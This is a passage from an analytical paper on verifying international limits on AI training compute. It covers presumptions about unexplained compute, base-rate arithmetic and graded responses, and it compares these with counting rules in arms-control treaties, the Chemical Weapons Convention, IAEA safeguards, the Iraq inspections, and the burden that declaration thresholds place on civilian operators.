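Ordinary variation in speed is enough to break a tight limit. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, according to the same paper, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves the example cluster a margin of only 0.6%. Some operators also deliberately run chips below full speed because users want quick answers.

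The paper suggests assuming the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice rather than a much higher theoretical figure. Verifiers could also help inefficient operators improve, perhaps with payment. Training runs already commonly reach about 50% utilisation, so the gains would be modest, and the help would transfer technology between states that may be rivals. For recomputation, the parties could agree on a maximum ratio of actual to necessary operations, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat.

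Companies sometimes have good reasons not to keep evidence of how they used their compute. To re-run a chatbot's work, a verifier needs the users' prompts, but some AI companies offer a service that does not retain them. The obstacle is privacy, since storing the data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of the computation. The paper suggests measures such as storing data for short periods, keeping only a random sample, and letting large customers hold their own logs. If an agreement adopted none of these, a company that protected its users' privacy could not rebut a presumption that its undocumented compute was used for training.

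Work unrelated to AI could also be counted as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power monitoring alone cannot tell AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. The weather service with 2,000 H100s can do about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If it could not document any of its forecasting, the strong rule would count all of that as training. It could show inspectors its code, which may not be sensitive, or move the forecasts to chips that are poor at AI. A bank that uses the same chips for trading models would find it harder to open its code to foreign inspectors.

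### How often a gap means cheating

Suppose that an agreement covers 1,000 operators and that 1% of them cheat. Suppose also that 80% of the cheats have unexplained gaps above the allowance, as do 5% of honest operators. These rates are invented, since nobody has yet run such a system. They produce these numbers:

- 10 operators cheat, and 8 of them have gaps;
- 990 operators are honest, and about 50 of them have gaps.

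Of the 58 or so operators with gaps, 8 (about 14%) are cheating. Punishing every gap would therefore punish about six honest operators for each cheat it caught. It would also miss the two cheats whose records were in order.

The result depends heavily on how often honest operators have gaps:

| Honest operators with gaps | Share of gaps that mean cheating |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 89% |

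Better record-keeping therefore makes the presumption more accurate, even if cheats become no easier to catch. More frequent checks, however, make an honest operator more likely to be wrongly presumed to have trained at some point. If honest operators each had a 5% chance of a gap in their records every quarter, and the quarters were independent, about 19% would have at least one gap in a year.

A court that required an accusation to be more likely true than not would reject one based only on a 14% probability. The argument for the presumption is that only the operator can produce the evidence. If the verifier always had to prove training, a cheating operator would do best to delete its logs, and the operators that kept the worst records would have an advantage. A presumption removes that advantage. The main objection is that it works by threatening operators, including honest ones, and a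 hostile government could use unexplained compute as a pretext. UN inspectors worked under a similar rule in Iraq, where the government had to account for its weapons programmes.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a related question in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), in which French customs law presumed a man to be a smuggler because he possessed a trunk of drugs. The Court accepted that criminal law may use presumptions, provided that states keep them within reasonable limits, take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. If governments enforced an AI agreement by prosecuting company managers, courts in Europe would apply that test.

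### Rebuttal, tolerances and graded consequences

A right of rebuttal is of little use to operators if only complete logs count as evidence. They should also be able to use invoices, electricity bills, customers' own records and interviews with engineers. They should only have to show that an innocent explanation is more likely than not, because they cannot account for 43 million chip-hours with certainty. The MIRI draft allows five days to explain a concern, which may be enough for one suspicious event but seems too short to reconstruct a quarter's work on 20,000 chips.

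The tolerance has to lie between the measurement error and the limit. A limit of 10^25 FLOP leaves some room for this in the example cluster, at least for one site in one quarter. A limit of 10^24 leaves almost none, since normal variation alone may exceed the margin. The verifier would then flag nearly every large operator, and a gap would be very weak evidence of guilt. An agreement with a low limit would have to rely more on direct checks for training, such as searching for saved copies of weights or the current monitoring that Kimpson tested.

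Consequences can also increase with the strength of the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a sequence of responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. The verifier could then investigate the particular site or staff more closely, ask for more intrusive access, demand that clusters pause, or apply part of a penalty. The partial penalty is meant to deter a party that plans many small, ambiguous violations.

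In the invented example, the verifier could easily ask all 58 operators for clarification. Suppose it then investigated all of them with a test that exposed 90% of the cheats and wrongly implicated 5% of the honest operators. The test would implicate about seven cheats and two or three honest operators, so about 74% of accusations would be correct. These figures hold only if the test uses new evidence, because an honest operator whose gap comes from poor logs would fail again if investigators rechecked the same logs.

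The example cluster needs only about 6 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a cheat could finish during a slow investigation. This is a reason to allow a pause early, before anyone has proved a violation. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 20,000 chips costs nearly $1 million a day, and most of the operators affected would be innocent. An agreement could compensate operators that the investigation cleared, which would also give the verifier a reason to finish quickly.

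Military action needs the strictest rule. Scher and colleagues describe protective actions as a last resort and require them to be necessary and proportionate, but "credible evidence" is a loose standard for an attack on another country's data centres. The treaty could specify that unexplained compute counts as credible evidence of a violation only if an independent source, such as a whistleblower or a saved copy of undeclared weights, supports it.

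## How earlier arms treaties chose between capability and use

Governments have had to choose before whether to count items by what they could do or by how their owners used them. They chose differently for missiles, chemicals and nuclear material, largely because inspectors could see different things in each case.

### Missiles

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were fitting single missiles with several warheads that could each fly to a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Satellites could photograph a missile's launcher (its silo or submarine tube) but could not show how many warheads the missile carried.

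#### SALT II: counting by type

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) in 1979, though the US Senate never approved it. Once either country had tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whichever missile it held, apart from those used only for tests and training. This was a strict capability-based rule, since neither country could take a silo off the count by making a promise about its use.

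The Soviet Union sought an exception for two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where some silos held older missiles without MIRVs but looked much like silos for a MIRVed missile. In the mid-1970s Fred Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Soviet negotiators would accept the rule for their three new missiles but considered the two fields "a special case". The Soviets eventually conceded, and the treaty counted every launcher in both fields as MIRVed.

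Neither side could inspect the other's bases, so each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts and promised not to hide anything deliberately. The rule for counting launchers overcounted multiple-warhead missiles, because some launchers on the MIRV list held missiles with one warhead, and it left out spare missiles altogether. In 1980 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* described a Soviet exercise in reloading SS-18 silos and complained that counting launchers almost encouraged countries to break out of the limit.

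SALT II did let a country take a bomber off the list by changing its hardware. The Soviet Union used 31 of its Myasishchev bombers as refuelling tankers. It agreed that, within six months of the treaty taking effect, it would give them visible features showing that they could no longer do a bomber's job.

#### START I: a fixed number for each type

START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads, but the parties did not count them one by one. They agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of launchers. For a new type, the number was normally the most re-entry vehicles that the missile had carried in a flight test. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, a missile that made the maneuvers for releasing a warhead in a test counted as having released one.

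This rule required much more access. Each side had to broadcast its missile test measurements, mostly without encryption, so that the other could work out how many warheads each missile type could carry. Inspectors could also check that no individual missile held more than its attributed number of warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) lists 28 short-notice inspections a year, as well as permanent American monitoring of the Soviet, later Russian, factory at Votkinsk that made mobile missiles.

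START's attributed totals became much too high as both countries removed warheads. The official *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* listed 5,576 warheads for the United States on 1 January 2009. Kristensen's *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (2009) put the number operationally deployed five weeks later at 2,203. The two figures use somewhat different definitions, but the treaty count was about two and a half times the deployed count. Part of the excess came from 100 empty American silos, which still counted as loaded because nobody had destroyed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

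Bombers, by contrast, could carry more weapons than they were counted as carrying. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

A country could lower the number of warheads counted for some missile types, but if it removed more than two per missile, it generally had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. START I applied a similar idea to cruise missiles. A new long-range model with a conventional warhead counted as nuclear unless the other side could tell it apart from the nuclear version. The owner could rebut this presumption by changing the design, but a statement of purpose was not enough.

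#### New START: counting what is on the missile

New START came closest to counting use. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), counted the warheads actually "emplaced" on deployed missiles. Each side declared its own total and updated it every six months. Ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, choose one missile at random and check it. Eight further inspections a year covered weapons that were not deployed.

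A few random checks a year can work well when the violation stays in place. If a country had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random checks a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them in the first year and 88% within two.

New START still undercounted bombers, because it counted each one as a single warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives a bomber's maximum load as 16 to 20 warheads. But neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none, and the negotiators had to pick a number. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

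| Treaty | What counted | Access needed | Overcounted | Undercounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Every launcher of a type tested with MIRVs | None on site | Launchers holding single-warhead missiles | Spare missiles |
| START I | A fixed number of warheads per missile type | Test data, many kinds of inspection, a watch on a factory | Part-loaded missiles and empty silos | Bomber weapons |
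| New START | Warheads on each deployed missile | Random checks of single missiles | Almost nothing | Bomber weapons |

#### What carries over to clusters

Like a missile silo, an AI cluster is easier for outsiders to find than to see inside. A rule modelled on SALT II would treat every cluster of a certain design as a training cluster once anyone had trained a frontier model on that design. A rule modelled on START I would attribute a fixed amount of training to each chip. It would count 1.6×10^26 FLOP of training against the example cluster every 90 days, even if the cluster only ran a chatbot. The true figure would then be zero, so the overcount would be far worse than the one for American warheads in 2009.

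The treaties' rules for lowering a declared count apply better to compute clusters. An operator that wanted a lower figure could remove the fast links between its groups of chips, as a missile owner had to replace the platform. Changing a network software setting should not be enough, because the operator could change it back the same day.

New START's method is the hardest to transfer to AI clusters. A crew needs time and heavy equipment to put more warheads on a missile, and the warheads are still there when the inspector arrives. The example cluster needs about 6 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP and can go back to running its chatbot afterwards. If it did this once a year, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of ten visits on random days fell within the run. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes 14 hours, the chance is under 2%. The operator could also stop the job while the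 inspectors were on their way from the airport. A verifier who wanted to count actual use would therefore need instruments that record continuously, which is closer to the monitoring at Votkinsk than to New START's visits.

### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses different tests for what it prohibits and for what companies must declare. The prohibition depends on purpose, so a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, which is used to disinfect drinking water, is on none of the convention's lists, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon.

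The clause about quantities lets inspectors compare the chemicals a factory holds with the amount its stated purpose requires. A factory that claims to make ink should not have ten times the chemicals that its ink sales require. An AI agreement could copy this test. If an operator claimed that the example cluster served a chatbot with 10,000 users, the cluster would have two H100s per user, and inspectors should ask what the rest of the computing is for.

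#### The declaration thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets an annual declaration threshold for each. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals; any amount for protective work, such as testing gas masks | All declared sites |
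| Schedule 2, the agent BZ | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors (ingredients) | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
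| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold for declaring a plant applies to what it produced, processed or consumed in any of the last three years, or expects to in the coming year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold applies only to production in the past year or the coming one.

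The Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration triggers do not exactly match either a capability rule or a use rule for AI. They depend on what a plant has done or plans to do, so an idle plant that could make 1,000 tonnes of phosgene has nothing to declare if it plans to stay idle. The purpose of the activity does not affect the duty to declare, so a plastics maker must declare its phosgene like any other producer. Operators of Schedule 2 plants must also state the purpose in their declarations, and inspectors can compare it with the plant's records. The nearest AI equivalent would be a duty to declare any cluster that performed more than a set number of FLOP in a year, for whatever purpose. Operators whose chips were switched off or in storage would have nothing to declare, and no one could avoid a declaration by describing training as inference.

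The row for pesticides shows that the drafters also considered capability. Plants that handle phosphorus and fluorine compounds often have the corrosion-resistant equipment needed to make nerve agents, so their threshold is lower than the one for solvent makers. The comparable hardware in an AI cluster would be its fast internal network.

#### Designed, constructed or used

The convention combines all the tests for weapons factories. A chemical weapons production facility is one designed, constructed or used, at any time since the start of 1946, to make Schedule 1 chemicals or certain others with almost no peaceful use, or to fill weapons. Facilities that can make less than a tonne a year are exempt. The definition covers a nerve agent factory that never opened, as well as a pesticide plant that once made a batch of nerve agent. The owner must destroy the facility unless the other parties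 let it convert the plant to peaceful work under inspection.

This definition works because a nerve agent factory differs from most chemical plants. Applied to AI, "designed or constructed for large training runs" would cover nearly every big cluster, because companies build clusters that can train models and then use the same clusters to serve customers. "Used" would cover any cluster that had trained a frontier model before the agreement began, so drafters would need a start date or a long list of exemptions.

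#### Traces

Chemicals also leave evidence behind. In 1992 investigators collected soil from Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier. A British laboratory found breakdown products of sarin and mustard gas in the soil. An AI chip holds no comparable evidence once its operator has cleared its memory, unless special hardware has saved a record.

The convention's inspections can therefore be slow. Any member may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it into the site. Destroying all the chemical traces in that time is difficult. The example cluster, by contrast, would perform another 7.8×10^24 FLOP in 108 hours, and its operator could erase the logs in minutes. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the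 procedure remains untested.

Chemicals also get used up, so a factory must buy more ingredients to make more product, and inspectors can compare its purchases with its sales. An operator that bought 20,000 chips has another 43.2 million chip-hours every quarter without buying anything. Purchase records for chips therefore show what a cluster can do, but not how much it has done.

### Nuclear material

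The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium through a country's nuclear industry, regardless of their stated purpose. Under its standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, safeguards cover all such material in peaceful use, from an early stage of processing onwards. A country can withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor, but must first make an arrangement with the Agency.

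The aim of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) standard safeguards agreement is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last three words, the IAEA does not have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb. An AI agreement could use the same wording for unexplained compute.

#### The significant quantity

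A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture.

The IAEA also uses the term "conversion time", meaning the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for spent reactor fuel. The IAEA tries to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of spent fuel within three months. The example cluster's conversion time for 10^25 FLOP is about 6 days, a little shorter than that of plutonium metal.

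A limit in FLOP serves the same purpose as the "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so a fixed limit becomes less effective.

#### Material unaccounted for

Operators keep a running account of the material in each part of a plant and periodically stop to measure what is there. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the resulting inventory listing, which gives the type, quantity, location and form of all the material. The IAEA compares it with the accounts and with its own inspectors' measurements. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

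MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. It should have 520 kg. If it measures 516 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg, or half of the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity.

A plant can have an MUF of 4 kg without any theft. Plutonium sticks to pipes, ends up in waste and is hard to measure in solution, so the figure is almost never zero and is sometimes negative. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so its typical annual error is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A theft would have to be about 3.3 times the typical error, or 264 kg, to have a 95% chance of being detected with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

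Annual accounts cannot meet the Agency's goal at such a plant, so the Agency also uses seals, cameras, more frequent balances and instruments inside the process. To rule out the loss of one significant quantity, the plant must account for 99.9% of its plutonium. That leaves a margin of 0.1%, compared with 0.6% of compute for the example cluster under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

#### How the Agency investigates a gap

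The Agency does not treat a gap as a diversion. In outline, it proceeds as follows:

1. Analysts compare the MUF with the expected measurement error, for the latest period and for several periods together.
2. If it is too large, they look for mistakes in the records and ask the operator to explain.
3. The operator measures again, which may mean cleaning out equipment to recover trapped material.
4. If the explanation is still inadequate, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the usual places.
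5. Its Board of Governors can report the country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

The last step puts a heavy burden on the country, since the Board does not have to find that a diversion took place. But the country first gets several chances to explain, and a political body makes the decision.

Japan's Tokai plant shows how a state can explain a plutonium shortfall. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than was calculated to be in the incoming fuel. The shortfall was enough for about 25 bombs. Three months later officials attributed about 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel casings, 29 kg to radioactive decay and the remaining 59 kg to measurement error. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diversion.

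The same process found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but inspectors' samples from the plant indicated several occasions over different years. The Agency requested a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the case to the Security Council. The Agency relied on the samples and the refusal, which are stronger evidence than a gap in the accounts.

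#### Chips are easier to count, and compute is harder

The chips themselves should be easier to account for than plutonium, because each chip is a separate object with a serial number, while plutonium can stick to pipes. Krawec proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that would list the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it.

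Compute accounting resembles the MUF calculation but has no closing stock. The Tokai investigators could check the waste tanks and the records of spent fuel because the plutonium still existed. Nobody can go back and measure last year's chip-hours. If the missing compute trained a model, the product is a file. At one byte per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The IAEA's sequence of questions suits AI only if the verifier collects its own measurements before any gap appears, because afterwards it can examine only the operator's records.

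### Iraq, 1991 to 2004

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and required it to destroy them under international supervision. In practice, Iraq had to prove what weapons it had made and what had happened to them.

That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons. It admitted this in 1992 but had few documents to support its account, and destroying the weapons without supervision had itself broken the resolution. Until July 1995 Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected the following month, and Iraq then handed over a large archive it had hidden at a farm.

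The UN inspectors in Iraq could reconcile their count of weapons where outsiders knew the starting number. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 Scud-type missiles, and the inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of them, partly by digging up remains. For weapons Iraq had made itself, the starting number came from Iraqi documents, which conflicted. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document listed 13,000, which left 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991 but could not provide convincing evidence.

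In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to make a full declaration. Inspectors returned, carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found no stockpiles. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq had, on a conservative estimate, between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. Nine days later Hans Blix, the head of the inspectors, told the Council that the missing items might exist but that nobody should jump to that conclusion. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

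The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find Iraq's banned weapons, judged in its 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. It did find a few old chemical munitions, and thought Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to resume his programmes once sanctions ended.

#### What the gaps were evidence of

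Gaps in Iraq's weapons accounts came from poor record-keeping in the 1980s and the secret destruction of weapons in 1991, so they were weak evidence of what Iraq had in 2003. Some governments nevertheless assumed that every missing tonne was still in storage. An AI agreement would repeat that mistake if it treated unexplained compute as proof that a forbidden model existed, because unexplained compute shows only that the operator could have trained one.

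Iraq also shows that an accused party may be unable to give the true explanation. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and were too afraid of him to admit it. Engineers at an AI company might likewise hide an embarrassing but lawful use of its chips for fear of being fired.

The case does not show that presuming the worst was unreasonable. Iraq had lied in its declarations, blocked inspectors at several sites and hidden documents for years, and a verifier who drew no conclusions from this would have rewarded it. Because Iraq was so obstructive, the case is weak evidence about how a presumption would treat a cooperative operator with poor logs. The war also did not follow from the gaps alone, since Powell relied on intelligence about mobile laboratories and aluminium tubes that turned out to be wrong.

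South Africa is a better guide to the cooperative case. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, before publicly admitting they had existed. When IAEA inspectors tried to reconstruct how much enriched uranium it had produced, they found an apparent discrepancy. South Africa opened its sites and the daily operating records of its enrichment plant, and the Agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with those records.

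#### Proving that something is gone

Like Iraq, an operator accused of a secret training run would have to prove that something had not happened or no longer existed. In early 2003 Iraq dug up bombs and fragments at a site where it said it had destroyed biological weapons, and inspectors could compare them with its account. An operator that admitted to training a forbidden model and said it had deleted the weights could not offer similar evidence, because an erased drive does not show that no other copy exists. No agreement should make an operator's compliance depend on proving a deletion.

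The timing is more favourable for AI than it was in Iraq. Most of Iraq's missing records concerned weapons made before any inspector had arrived, and by 2003 some of the disputed events were 20 years old. An AI agreement could require meters and records from a fixed date, and count undocumented compute against an operator only from then on. Models trained before that date would need a separate rule, since the records that could have shown what was trained may never have existed.

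## What broad declaration rules cost civilian operators

A rule that counts hardware requires declarations from many operators who will never train a frontier model. They would bear four kinds of cost:

- paperwork, which is hardest on small firms and university departments without compliance staff;
- disclosure of secrets, which matters most to cloud providers, AI companies and national laboratories;
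- restrictions that follow a declaration, such as inspections or an order to move chips, which would disrupt hospitals and universities most;
- lost investment, when a company builds a cluster in another country or not at all, which hurts cloud providers and the places they would have built in.

### Paperwork and the response to the US proposal

The best evidence on paperwork comes from the 2024 US proposal, which covered very large training runs and clusters of about 50,000 H100s or more. In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that companies would spend 5,000 hours a year in total answering its questions. It expected at most 15 companies to report, or about 333 hours each, which is eight weeks of one person's time. The Bureau described them all as well-resourced technology companies and certified that the rule would have no significant impact on small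 companies.

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that the 333-hour estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also concluded that the figure was too low. It listed the staff who would have to contribute, including cluster engineers, model developers and testers, planners who forecast customer demand, and lawyers. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, added that quarterly reports could burden start-ups. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and the other two wanted reports once or twice a year.

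None of the three gave its own estimate of the hours. Each represents businesses that would benefit from a lighter rule, and some of their members would probably have had to report. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check who was right. SIIA's concern about start-ups is hard to reconcile with the thresholds, since few start-ups own 50,000 H100s.

Even a large error in the estimate would have mattered little to the companies covered. If the true figure had been ten times higher and staff time cost $150 an hour, each company would have spent about $500,000 a year on paperwork. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $876 million a year that 50,000 H100s would earn at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour.

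The same paperwork would be a serious burden on a small operator. A cluster of 16 H100s earns about $280,000 a year at that price. At the Bureau's original figure of 333 hours, the paperwork would cost $50,000, or 18% of the cluster's earnings.

The three groups also objected to how the Bureau would handle the reports. Companies were to notify the Bureau by email, and SIIA pointed out that anyone who broke into an inbox could find both the encrypted attachments and the passwords sent separately. All three asked whether the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that had not changed. For unchanged clusters, CCIA suggested a short statement that the cluster was still running, which would also work well for a treaty register.

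In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that promotes innovation, argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. It also noted that open-source projects often have no clear owner, so volunteers would struggle to report who held a model's weights and how they protected them. Both objections are stronger against a trigger based on training runs than against one based on clusters. A cluster normally has an owner and an address, and nobody can measure the performance of a model that the cluster has not yet trained.

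Not every respondent wanted a lighter rule. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a registry of large groups of advanced chips on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Chip makers would report big sales, and data centres would report how many chips they hold. This would shift some of the work from AI developers to companies that already keep sales and stock records.

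### How far this carries over to a treaty

A treaty that counts only hardware would probably require less paperwork than the US evidence suggests. Most of the Bureau's required questions were about models, including safety test results and how weights were protected. The register in the MIRI draft covers only hardware, and a well-run data centre already has most of the hardware details on file.

The Bureau's 333-hour estimate is little guide to the cost of inspections, because the US proposal did not include any. Inspectors need escorts, and may need to stop servers to read serial numbers or fit seals. If an inspection took a tenth of the example cluster's chips out of service for a day, the operator would lose about $96,000 in chip-hours, nearly twice the yearly cost of the 333 hours.

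The two schemes also differ in who reads the reports. Under the US proposal, companies would have reported to their own government, and the law forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a rival government would see at least some of it. Companies that worried about emailing reports to the US government would have a much stronger objection to sharing them with a rival.

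### How the number of operators grows as the threshold falls

No one has a full count of AI clusters, but Epoch AI's *Data centers* allows a rough estimate. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, an average of about 159 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates that its data include about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

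The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 147,000 H100-equivalents and 129 megawatts for a Meta site at Aiken, and 48,000 and 118 megawatts for a site at Ulanqab in China. If the average is 800 per megawatt, the 99 sites hold about 12.6 million H100-equivalents. Dividing by their 46% share gives a world total of about 27 million, rounded here to 25 million. That is plausible, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total above 15 million in January.

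If the world has 25 million H100-equivalents, at most 250 sites can have 100,000 or more. The real number must be much lower, because some sites are far larger and many are smaller. A few giant sites raise the average among Epoch's 99 sites, so perhaps 40 of the 99 exceed 100,000. Allowing for sites missing from the data, 60 is a reasonable guess.

For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold cut in size multiplies the number of clusters by a constant factor. The factor must be below ten, because at ten, sites of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 41 million in total, more than the world's stock. A factor of three to five gives a total of 22 to 30 million, which fits the estimate above.

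The table shows these counts and how soon Scher and colleagues think authorities could register clusters of each size after their agreement takes effect. It also lists the methods they consider most useful to foreign verifiers.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Most sites possible | Rough estimate | Registered by | Useful ways to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 250 | 60 | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
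| 10,000 or more | 2,500 | 180–300 | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 or more | 25,000 | 540–1,500 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 or more | 250,000 | 1,600–7,500 | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes an older database that leaves out clusters built after 2024 if they have fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the count at 100 is an extrapolation and could be several times too high or too low.

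On these estimates, lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 100 multiplies the number of declared sites by 9 to 25 but adds only 7% to 18% of the world's AI compute. Whether that is worth the burden depends mainly on the training limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a treaty with that limit could exempt small operators, provided it also covers runs spread over many sites. The same cluster reaches the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so that draft would have to cover clusters of this size.

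A lower threshold also changes who declares. The declarants in the top row would be mostly cloud companies and AI developers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies already employ large legal and compliance teams.

A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover some public research centres. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany with 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips and the Alps system in Switzerland with 10,752. Each GH200 contains a processor of the same generation as the H100 and about as fast. A threshold of 100 would also cover Delta, a university machine in Illinois whose 440 A100 chips equal about 140 H100s. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* notes that many such clusters are built for tasks unrelated to AI, even though their chips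 could run it. Most hospitals would be covered only near the MIRI threshold of 16.

### What a declaration reveals

Declaring the capacity of the largest American sites would reveal little, because outsiders already publish it. Epoch AI gives the chip type, chip count, power and estimated cost of Meta's Aiken site, so a declaration would only confirm or correct those figures. In its older database, however, Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures, after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. The same kind of list would therefore reveal more about China's sites than about American ones.

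Companies' plans for new clusters are more sensitive than the clusters they already have. The US proposal would have covered clusters that companies intended to acquire within six months, which would show competitors how much capacity a cloud provider was about to add. National laboratories face a harder problem. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, for example, simulates nuclear weapons on chips that can also train AI models. Its existence is public, but the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors check what it computes.

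#### Filterability

States have failed to agree on inspections before because of what inspectors might see. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

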